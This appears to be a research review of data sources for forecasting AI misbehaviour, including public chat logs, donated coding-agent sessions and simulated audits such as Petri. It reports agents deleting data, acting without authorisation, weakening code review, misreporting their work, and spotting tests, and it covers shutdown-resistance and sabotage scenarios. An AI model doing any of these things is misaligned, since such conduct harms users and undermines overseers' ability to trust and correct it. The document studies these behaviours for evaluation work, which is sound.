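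Better privacy technology could further reduce the supply of conversations that can be labeled. In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing client-side encryption for ChatGPT, which would encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. It planned to use automated systems to detect safety problems and to pass only serious cases to human reviewers. Under that design, a transcript could exist for years and only the user would be able to label it.

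## WildChat and other public collections of chats

Researchers outside the AI companies can't access providers' logs, but they can use chats that people agreed to publish or shared online themselves. Among these public collections, WildChat has unusually good supporting evidence because OpenAI has compared results from it with those from private ChatGPT traffic.

### Free access in exchange for publication

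Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the chats in *WildChat* through two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, where developers host small AI applications. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and anyone could use them for free without an account. Visitors first had to accept an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then agree in a second window that it "may be published or shared". Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, the team collected about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. It removed the personal details that its software recognised and published the rest, along with each user's country and state and a scrambled version of the IP address.

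This is much clearer consent than OpenAI has for most ChatGPT logs, where many users have only left a setting unchanged. But it covers only the person who clicked, not anyone else mentioned in the chat.

The offer mostly reached people who were already familiar with AI. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat's website, acknowledges that the chatbots mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums. About 30% of the data came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT at the time.

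Anonymity probably also attracted people who wanted sexual content or wanted to get around the model's rules. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of users' messages, mostly for sexual content. Many users also pasted in jailbreaks from the internet, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. One called "Narotica", which requests explicit stories, appears 3,903 times from 211 users. Some of these users presumably wanted the stories, so their chats count as real deployment, but others may only have been testing whether the jailbreak worked.

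*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. For each service, the table shows the share of conversations on various subjects, counting only people who used it on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Business and finance | 6.4% | 9.2% |
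| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Copilot's usage is itself skewed, since it belongs to a search engine and people often used it for quick lookups. But WildChat and Copilot differ greatly, and WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use.

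A small number of heavy users also affect the mix of tasks. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found that writing stories was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but explaining things was the most common in a sample with only one conversation per IP address. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they want to know what a typical conversation looks like or what a typical user asks for.

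### What people typed and what they probably withheld

Many people shared personal information in WildChat, even though strangers could read their chats. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a detector of personal information over the collection, and it flagged more than 70% of queries, although the collectors had already removed what they could. This figure overstates real disclosure because the detector also flags names of fictional characters, but the team did find real email addresses, business correspondence and a passport number. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject such as drug use or sexual preferences.

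WildChat therefore has plenty of private material, but not necessarily the same kinds as ChatGPT. To ask about a suspicious invoice, a bookkeeper would have had to find a page on Hugging Face, agree to have the chat published and paste in a supplier's bank details. Few careful bookkeepers would do that, and an employer's confidentiality rules would often forbid it. Someone who wanted erotic fiction without creating an account had much less reason to hesitate.

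Researchers cannot measure this gap from WildChat alone, because people who declined its terms never reached the chatbot and left no conversations to compare.

### Scripts in the larger release

The collectors kept the service running, and a later release, WildChat-4.8M, contains about 3.2 million public conversations up to July 2025. It resembles a collection of chats much less than the first release does. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of its conversations share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. Most of the largest groups with a shared opening appear in sudden bursts after September 2024, apparently because developers had started using the free service in place of a paid API.

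The most common template, which accounts for about 200,000 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat on Blockman Go, a gaming platform. If software was forwarding players' messages, those players probably never saw the consent screens. Other templates are for labeling financial terms or checking whether a text is a job advertisement.

These requests mostly count as deployment, so the provenance label is probably right, but a random sample would give a lot of weight to a few people's scripts. Researchers can remove the templates or count each one once. OpenAI's validation may not apply to the larger release, because OpenAI used the first release, which ends before the bursts.

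### How well WildChat predicts ChatGPT's misbehaviour

In June 2026 OpenAI published two accounts of the same line of work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) covers five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues cover GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so some of their figures differ.

In both, the researchers replayed about 100,000 random WildChat conversations with each newer model and compared the rates of bad replies with the rates in that model's real ChatGPT traffic.

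Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 24 or 4 per 100,000. Forecasts this accurate can tell a rare problem from a common one, but they are far too rough to show that a new model is 30% better than the last. Individual forecasts can be much less accurate. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set, the range that covered 95% of the forecasts extended to errors of about a factor of 11.

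This is still better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old, written by an unusual group of people to much weaker models. As with the forecasts from private logs, some of the match could be because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. Sheahan and Carroll partly address this by ranking the models within each category, first by how often they showed the behaviour on WildChat and then by how often they did so in production. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour.

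Williams and colleagues report that on the simpler question of which of two models would do better, WildChat was right 63.9% of the time. That is significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but an auditor who relied on it would name the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

As with private logs, the sample size limits how rare a behaviour can be and still be likely to appear. A behaviour with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

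### Where the forecasts break down

WildChat is least useful for behaviours specific to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting how much work the model has completed. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others.

The same post gives an average error factor of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are agent-related. An error factor can't be smaller than 1, so an ordinary average of at least 37 for those six doesn't fit with an overall average of 3.6. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, and most likely a few very large errors dominate the 37. The direction of the result is believable either way, because WildChat's users had a text box and no tools, and the comparison was with ChatGPT, which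 involves far less agent work than a coding product does.

Another handicap for outside auditors is that they usually can't read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI simulated this by hiding the reasoning from the grader. For misalignment categories, the average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the three-model paper, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the five-model post. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. For most other categories, the age and narrowness of the conversations seem to be a bigger problem than the missing reasoning.

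The conversations are also short. Sheahan and Carroll found that about 67% of their sample had two user messages or fewer, and that 3% contained only a greeting. If models never misbehave in response to a greeting, these conversations lower every measured rate by about 3%, which is trivial compared with an error factor of 2.44. The lack of long conversations is more serious for problems such as emotional reliance, which may take many messages to develop.

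Hicke and Tomlinson each labeled a sample of WildChat conversations by hand, judging whether the model had completed the user's task. They agreed on only 62% of labels, largely because one of them counted a polite answer to "Hi" as a completed task and the other didn't.

The validation probably makes WildChat look better than it would if an outside researcher used it, for two reasons. OpenAI generated the replies with the same safety systems that surround its live product, whereas an outside researcher who calls the API may get a different set-up. OpenAI's replays of private traffic showed how much such a mismatch can matter. The production rates also leave out users who withhold their chats, so WildChat has not been tested on those conversations.

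The results also may not carry over to other companies' models. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models best. Anthropic or Google could settle this for their own models by repeating the comparison with their own logs.

### The close match with Petri's ranking

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies. They gave the models 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour.

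Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, 53 were in the same order. With no ties, these figures imply that one model's position differed by two places between the rankings, two models' positions differed by one place, and the other eight matched exactly.

The agreement is surprising, since one method uses everyday requests and the other uses elaborate traps. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models that behave safely in ordinary chats may also tend to behave safely when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or refusing the wrong requests, rather than the rare and dangerous behaviour Petri is meant to find. They don't know which explanation is correct.

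The second explanation seems more likely. A greeting or a request for a short story gives a model hardly any opportunity to deceive its overseers, so such prompts probably don't measure deception directly. If this is right, the match is better evidence about what goes into Petri's overall score than about WildChat's ability to detect serious danger.

Some of the agreement may reflect release dates, since both methods show models improving over time. Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to identify the models behind some unlabelled points on the Petri chart. They don't report how well a ranking by date alone would have matched.

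They also raise the possibility that an OpenAI grader favours OpenAI's models. Replacing the grader with o3 changed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models. This shows that the ranking is stable, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the test can't rule out a preference that both graders share.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M and its many testers

LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large as the first WildChat release but is less clearly deployment data. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 through a free website that required no registration. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. They could chat with one model or compare two. In the Chatbot Arena's "battle" mode, two anonymous models answered side by side and the user could vote for the better reply.

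Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. A large share of the collection could therefore count as evaluation if chats are classified by the sender's purpose, though a person can compare two models with a question they really want answered. The team also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in batches, and warns that the data may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard benchmarks. A researcher who labels the whole collection "deployment" would mislabel some test questions.

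These oddities can show up as topics. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both collections, shows a distinct cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and one of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat. A single Midjourney template accounts for more than 145,000 conversations in the larger WildChat release, so the cluster isn't good evidence of widespread interest in image prompts.

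### ShareChat and conversations published as links

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* from conversations with commercial chatbots instead of a research website. ChatGPT and its competitors let users create a public link to a conversation. The team searched for these links in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, and recovered 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 72% came from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude.

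| | WildChat, first release | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Source | Free chatbots on Hugging Face | Free site for trying and comparing models | Shared links from five commercial chatbots |
| Consent to research | Explicit, before the chat | Through terms of use | None at the time of the chat |
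| Average turns | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% | 3.08%, from a small sample | 2.9% |
| Likely errors in a "deployment" label | People trying out jailbreaks or the chatbot | Model comparisons, benchmark questions, scripted batches | Chats staged for an audience |

The users in ShareChat didn't know that researchers would read their messages, so they had no reason to behave differently for a study, but they also never agreed to take part in one. Yan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, collected only public pages and removed personal details. But someone who creates a link to show a colleague an answer may not expect the chat to end up in a dataset. WildChat handled this much better by asking users for consent on two screens.

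ShareChat also has a selection problem that WildChat doesn't. WildChat's users agreed to publication before they typed anything, so the model's replies couldn't influence which conversations were included. ShareChat's conversations come from links that people usually decided to share after seeing the reply, perhaps because it was useful, funny or outrageous. The proportion of bad replies in ShareChat is therefore a poor estimate of how often those chatbots gave bad replies. Replay would reduce this problem because a new model would write the final reply, but the earlier turns would still come from a conversation that somebody thought worth sharing.

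Some users probably also planned from the start to share their chats. A person who asks a chatbot a trick question so they can post its mistake on social media is running an evaluation. Researchers can't tell from ShareChat's records which users did this and which needed an answer.

Yan and colleagues say of WildChat and ShareChat that "neither distribution constitutes a ground truth", and recommend using both. Biswas and Lin (2026) use both in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of how people react to chatbots' claims. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 30.3% of replies to checkable claims in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The collections differ in their models, products and users, so the gap has no single explanation, but it gives a rough idea of how much a result can depend on the choice of collection.

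A plugin called ShareLM lets people contribute chats they have already had, which is another form of consent. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) combines these contributions with existing datasets, for a total of over 2.3 million conversations. The source of each part matters to anyone using the whole collection as deployment data. It includes WildChat, so adding WildChat separately would count those conversations twice. It also includes an early Anthropic dataset in which, by Zheng and colleagues' count, 143 people produced almost 339,000 conversations. Those people were paid to judge the model's replies.

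## Coding sessions from employees and volunteers

Public chat collections contain very little agent work, and agent sessions are harder to collect than chats. Suppose a building firm's payment script starts paying some suppliers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent reads the source code, opens a settings file containing the database password, looks up last month's payments, runs the tests and edits the script. The transcript then contains the firm's code, a working password and several suppliers' bank details, while a chat about the same problem might contain only a pasted error message.

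Coding sessions are also harder to replay than chats. A new model needs only the text to continue a chat, but if it continues the developer's session, it might open a log file that the first model never opened, and the replay has to supply the contents. This kind of problem comes up often because agents make so many tool calls. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the public collection that Transluce graded, they average about 110 per session.

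In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to turn 11,260 public coding sessions into tasks that other agents could run, and ended up with 109, just under 1%. They also required several rounds of user feedback and a result they could check, so a looser kind of replay could use more of the sessions. But they rejected any session whose main purpose depended on private credentials, live services or running a deployment, and those are probably the sessions in which a careless agent can do the most damage.

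### OpenAI's tool simulator

OpenAI has tried to replay such sessions using its own staff's work. Williams and colleagues left employees and Codex out of their ChatGPT forecasts, but ran a separate experiment on roughly 120,000 internal Codex sessions. Employees' sessions are convenient to use because OpenAI already has their code and runs many of the services they use. They are also the right sessions for studying what a new model might do inside OpenAI, where a misaligned agent could cause serious harm before the model reaches any customer.

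Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would defeat the purpose, because it could cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict. In the invoice example, it might pay the suppliers a third time. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, the tool simulator, write the result that each tool call would have produced. A simulator with no other information has to guess what is in a file. They gave theirs four aids:

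- **The original transcript.** If the new model makes the same database query as the old one, the simulator can return the same answer, and for a similar query it can adapt the answer. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The transcript helps less once the new model takes a very different route.
- **The matching codebase.** The simulator has a copy of the code as it was at the time, including files the developer hadn't yet added to the project's history. If a command needs no network or other outside system, the simulator can run it and return the real output.
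- **A database of past tool results.** The simulator can look up calls from other sessions to see what, say, a payment service's reply normally looks like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look things up on the network but can't change anything. The records may have changed since the original session, so this is probably more useful for documentation than for last month's payments.

To test the result, Williams and colleagues showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four; 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the endings apart. Each aid seemed to help on its own and to add to the benefit of the others.

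This is a good result, though the test had some weaknesses. Over eight rounds, agents alternately improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge. This made the judge fairly hard to fool, but it also adapted the simulator to that particular judge. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the judge may have missed the kind of mistake it makes itself. The real endings also came from GPT-5.4, while the simulated ones came from GPT-5.5. Either the judge couldn't use that difference to tell them apart, which would be impressive, or GPT-5.5's style happened to look more real and compensated for flaws in the tool results.

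When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real internal traffic. For forecasting, this similarity matters more than whether a judge can tell replays from real sessions. Newer models may be harder to convince that a replay is real, as signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra's replays suggest.

The 120,000 sessions were randomly sampled only from those for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so work that spanned several systems may be underrepresented. A careful provenance label for these replays would also mark where the tool results switch from real to simulated.

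### Roger's check at Anthropic

A company knows which product its employees' sessions came through and who was using it, which could make the sessions easy to label. In 2025 Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this on prompts from the company's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. He reported the result in a comment on *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (Pimpale, Giles and colleagues, 2025), a post that compares 162 ways of asking a model whether an interaction is a test.

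Roger took 100 prompts at random and adapted one of the post's questions, which asks whether the main aim is to help a real user with a genuine task or to test the AI's performance. Claude Sonnet 4 answered three times for each prompt. Roger pasted in the whole prompt, including the list of tools, as a block of text instead of asking the question at the end of the conversation. The worry was that a model continuing a conversation in which it had behaved badly might excuse itself by saying the situation was fake.

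Sonnet 4 classified 94 of the 100 prompts as real all three times. Roger thought the other six might be internal evaluations. If so, labelling the whole channel as deployment would mislabel about 6% of its prompts, though with a sample of only 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

Even that range depends on Sonnet 4 being right. Marius Hobbhahn, who supervised the project behind the post, replied that it would be interesting to see how the same question performed on Anthropic's internal evaluations. Without that result, nobody can tell how many of the 94 were realistic tests. The question's wording also affects the results. Roger got far more false alarms, including on prompts that were obviously ordinary work, with another of the post's questions, which tells the model that some evaluations may have been mixed in with real transcripts.

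Deployment sessions could also be mistaken for evaluations. Employees of an AI company build evaluations as part of their work. If an engineer asks Claude Code to write a new benchmark, the session is deployment because the engineer wants the code, but the transcript will be full of talk about tests and scores. A model that reads only the text could easily label the session an evaluation.

Inside an AI company, the channel a session came through is a weaker guide to its purpose than it might appear, because staff use the same tool to do their work and to test it. The company can fix much of this without using a model. Its evaluation software could mark every request it sends, and its logs could record whether a person or an automated job started the session. A model's guess would still be useful for choosing which transcripts to check by hand. But if researchers deleted every prompt that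 Sonnet 4 classified as a test, only prompts it classified as real would remain, and any later measurement would overstate how well it recognises real use.

### Developers who publish their own sessions

Under the same post, another commenter wished for a dataset of agent transcripts from real use. Volunteers have since started to supply one. DataClaw, a free tool by Peter O'Malley, collects the session histories that Claude Code, Codex and other agents leave on a developer's computer and publishes them on Hugging Face. The histories include the user's messages and the agent's replies, reasoning and tool calls. O'Malley calls it "a performance art project" and presents it as a protest against Anthropic, which in his view built its models on freely shared information and then stopped others from doing the same with its data.

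An early version of DataClaw left out the results of tool calls, so donations from that time lack much of what a replay needs. The current version includes them, but researchers still don't have the developer's files or services. When Li and colleagues replayed DataClaw sessions, they had the new model continue without making any tool calls. They also had to infer which agent software had produced many of the sessions.

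Li and colleagues used 115 DataClaw transcripts as examples of deployment, along with 13 from Traced.run, a curated subset of sessions that went wrong. In the Traced.run transcripts, agents took actions nobody had authorised, did more than they were asked, or deleted data. The people running the agents flagged the misbehaviour themselves.

These flags are valuable because a developer knows things that a later reader can't see. Zhang found that graders often couldn't judge how serious a skipped test was without the codebase, whereas the developer who lost the data knows how serious the loss was. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also relies on developers' knowledge, in a much larger set of 20,574 sessions, and counts something as misalignment only if the developer pushed back on it. Both approaches miss whatever the developer didn't notice, including any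 successful deception.

The thirteen transcripts illustrate misbehaviour, but they can't show how often it happens, because there are too few of them and they were chosen for having gone wrong. Li and colleagues also cut each transcript to a fixed length around the misbehaviour. If the developer had permitted a deletion much earlier in the session, a grader reading the shortened version would wrongly call the deletion unauthorised.

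### What redaction leaves in

DataClaw replaces usernames with codes and searches for email addresses, passwords and access keys, including in the tool results. It also flags long random-looking strings that might be secrets. Developers can leave out whole projects and add names to hide. The instructions tell them to export a local copy and review it before publishing, and warn that the redaction is "NOT foolproof".

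Images are probably the largest gap. DataClaw exports them but doesn't anonymise them, so a screenshot of the payments table would keep every supplier's name and account number. The manual review is also easy to skip. Before publishing, the developer has to supply a statement that they checked the data, but DataClaw's example already provides the wording, including a claim to have scanned 20 sessions. Many developers will have their coding agent run the whole process, and an agent that tends to exaggerate what it has checked could fill in that statement without anyone reading a session.

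Since April 2026, developers have been able to share sessions even more quickly by uploading the raw files to Hugging Face without preprocessing (*Agent Traces on the Hub*, 2026). This gives researchers complete transcripts, but it is a privacy concern for anyone whose details are in them.

SWE-chat involves more central checking. Baumann and colleagues ran software over every user message and agent reply to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and used a second program to find credentials. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) built a new dataset from SWE-chat and still redacted the data again before release, replacing personal identifiers such as email addresses and deleting raw session logs that developers had saved in their projects.

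### Employers, colleagues and licences

O'Malley tells developers that the dataset DataClaw produces "is yours to share". That is probably true of a hobby project, but code that someone writes at work usually belongs to the employer. DataClaw has the agent ask about company names, client names and internal web addresses so that it can hide them, but the code itself is still published, and the agent isn't told to ask whether the employer agrees.

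Like the suppliers mentioned in chats, a developer's colleagues have even less say. Their names can appear in the code's history, review comments and messages the developer pastes into the session.

SWE-chat mostly avoids the problem with employers. Baumann and colleagues take sessions only from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and only if the project's licence allows redistribution. The developers have installed a logging tool and published the logs. SWE-chat has an open licence, ODC-By 1.0, which lets others build new datasets from it if they credit the source. DataClaw's licence covers only the tool, so researchers have to check the terms of each donated dataset, and a licence from someone who didn't own the code may be worth very little.

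An AI company doesn't need another employer's permission to use its own staff's coding sessions, but the employees' consent may be an issue. Williams and colleagues mention users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, but only when describing the ChatGPT experiments. Employees can reasonably expect their company to monitor its own agents, and security is a good reason to do it. Training a model on the sessions raises a separate question of consent, and employees may find it hard to refuse.

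### How closely they resemble customers

The last column of this table is inferred from how each source works. Members of SyFI, a research group at the University of Washington, published their everyday coding sessions to help people design faster AI servers (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, *TraceLab*, 2026). The collection has since grown to 8,058 sessions from 52 users, according to SyFI's *TraceLab* website.

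| Source | Whose sessions | How a session gets in | Likely difference from ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex replays | Employees | Random sample of those with full code state | Experts with internal tools and an unusual codebase |
| Roger's check | Anthropic employees | Random sample | The same, plus tests run by staff |
| SyFI | Mainly a university research group | Everyday use | Much more research on computer systems |
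| SWE-chat | Open-source developers | Developer turns on logging | Early adopters working on public code |
| DataClaw | Individual developers | Developer publishes past sessions | Few confidential projects, and some sympathy with the protest |

Baumann and colleagues partly check whether volunteers are typical users by comparing Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat with figures Anthropic published from its own traffic. Agents work without interruption for broadly similar lengths of time in both. But in SWE-chat the agent stops to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic reported. Volunteers may give clearer instructions than most customers, or the two teams may have counted differently.

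A few people can also have a large effect on the results. In Zhang's study, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which agents in SWE-chat weakened monitoring or review. If that user supplied only a small share of the sessions, the rate for everyone else would be about 1% instead of 1.9%. The user's projects had explicit code review rules that agents could break, so the high count doesn't necessarily mean the user was unlucky or careless. A lack of such rules may also help explain why Transluce found almost no severe cases among its own staff. DataClaw is probably even more concentrated, since the 2,228 sessions that Wu and colleagues started with came from 32 donated datasets.

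Failed sessions may be missing as well. SWE-chat's logging tool links sessions to saved changes in the code, so it may not capture work that the developer gave up on. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and were rated zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. DataClaw, like ShareChat, has the problem that people choose what to publish after seeing the result.

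Staff sessions avoid that kind of selection if the company samples from all of them. They are probably better than donations for estimating how often agents misbehave in one workplace, but donations cover more kinds of projects and are open to outsiders. Neither provides much evidence about companies that use agents on confidential code under contracts that forbid training, or about people who don't code, such as a bookkeeper who lets an agent handle the firm's email.

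## Simulated users and environments as substitutes

Researchers who can't get transcripts of a bookkeeper's email agent can have one AI model play the bookkeeper while another acts as the agent. Simulation doesn't expose any supplier's bank details, and it can produce situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The provenance label is also certain, because every simulated transcript comes from an evaluation, but it is unclear whether such a transcript can substitute for one from deployment.

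### How Petri generates a scenario

Petri automates tests with simulated users and environments. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A run involves three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor simulates everyone and everything it interacts with, and the judge scores the result. Petri's ranking of models nearly matched one from WildChat prompts.

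1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, such as "Test whether an accounts assistant approves a payment to a changed bank account when the user is in a hurry."
2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a product's developer normally supplies), defines tools such as an email search, and sends a message as the user.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. There is no real mailbox, so the auditor makes up the emails that the search returns.
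4. The exchange continues for a set number of turns. If the target refuses or suspects a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests.

The auditor has to invent details as it goes, and many of them look fake. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with more detailed seed instructions and a classifier that sends anything implausible back to the auditor for rewriting before the target sees it. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. They also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets missed them, so a lower score for taking drastic action didn't always mean that a model had noticed the opportunity and declined it.

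### Separating the task from the environment

A target model might recognise a test because the tool results look fake, or because users rarely make such requests in real deployments. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls these environment-driven and task-driven awareness.

Better simulation can reduce environment-driven awareness. Task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, since a model asked to weaken the monitoring of its successor has good reason to be suspicious. But it also undermines the test less, because if the same request would make the model equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real use.

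To separate the two, Souly and colleagues started with real records of AISI staff using Claude Code. A model summarised the task in each record, and an auditor then tried to recreate the session from the summary. They ran these tasks in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). One was the original Petri, and they built the other on top of it by intercepting Claude Code's requests to Anthropic and imitating Claude Code's tools and context management. They also ran invented scenarios in which the target had a chance to sabotage AI safety research.

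| Environment | Ordinary tasks from staff use | Tasks with a chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Real Claude Code | Deployment transcripts | None available |
| AISI's scaffold | Simulated | Simulated |
| Original Petri | Simulated | Simulated |

The environment changes down the left-hand column while the task stays roughly the same, and the task changes across each of the lower rows. Unfortunately, the cell that would show how suspicious a model is of sabotage tasks in real use is empty, and the argument that task-driven awareness does little harm depends on that level of suspicion.

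The researchers then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling AISI's scaffold from real use, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage tasks, Sonnet 4.5 rated AISI's scaffold as less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of pairs. But all the models rated the simulated sabotage sessions as more test-like than real use, often because the stakes were so high.

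This is good evidence that the scaffold removed many environmental clues, but worse-than-chance accuracy implies that the transcripts still differed. A judge that is wrong 60% of the time is responding to some difference, and a model that learned to use that difference correctly would be right 60% of the time. All the real transcripts also came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge generated its own simulated ones, so an Opus judge was comparing its own work with another model's. GPT-5 was included in the sabotage tests but not in these comparisons.

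Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This result is less reassuring if the models didn't believe the scenarios were real. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%.

### Real props and extra computation

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work from. To measure the effect, they showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the simulated transcript for the real one. Guessing would give 50%, and AISI's 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 38%.

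The real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempt a coding agent to tamper with an impossible test. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, so the task was the main obstacle.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds two techniques. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next action, a copy of the target explains what makes the draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then picks whichever version looks more like deployment. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of refinement, and the four resulting versions were compared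 in pairs until one was left. The other technique, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and intercepts its traffic, so the system prompt and tool definitions are the product's own.

The table shows the realism win rates. The team tested critique refinement on up to 149 general scenarios, and DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each.

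| Target, also used as judge | General: Petri | General: critique refinement | Coding: Petri | Coding: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the techniques gave the best result for every target in the coding scenarios, but for GPT-5.5 that was only 9%.

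These figures mix the effects of task and environment, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also used AISI's approach, starting simulations from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and comparing each with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique alone reached a 20% win rate, so the judge was right more than 80% of the time even though the task was the same. AISI's near-parity with real use doesn't seem to have lasted. The newer models are probably better at spotting simulations, though the transcripts and judging instructions also differed.

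The reasoning of Kissane and colleagues' judge shows some of the remaining clues. It often described simulated sessions as "too clean", or cited unrealistic users, artificial pressure and contradictory tool results. With the real materials, the first three problems came up less often but the last came up slightly more, probably because the auditor had a more complicated world to keep track of. Real codebases don't help with chat, and giving the auditor examples of real users' messages for sycophancy tests made its own messages hardly more realistic.

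### When realism changes the test

A simulated conversation can become more realistic because it no longer tests what it was meant to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how faithfully each audit followed its seed instruction. With critique refinement, the score for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1, while the other targets' scores fell less. GPT-5.5's feedback caused the drop, since only about 9% of its critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The realism gains persisted in scenarios where the auditor stayed close to its instructions.

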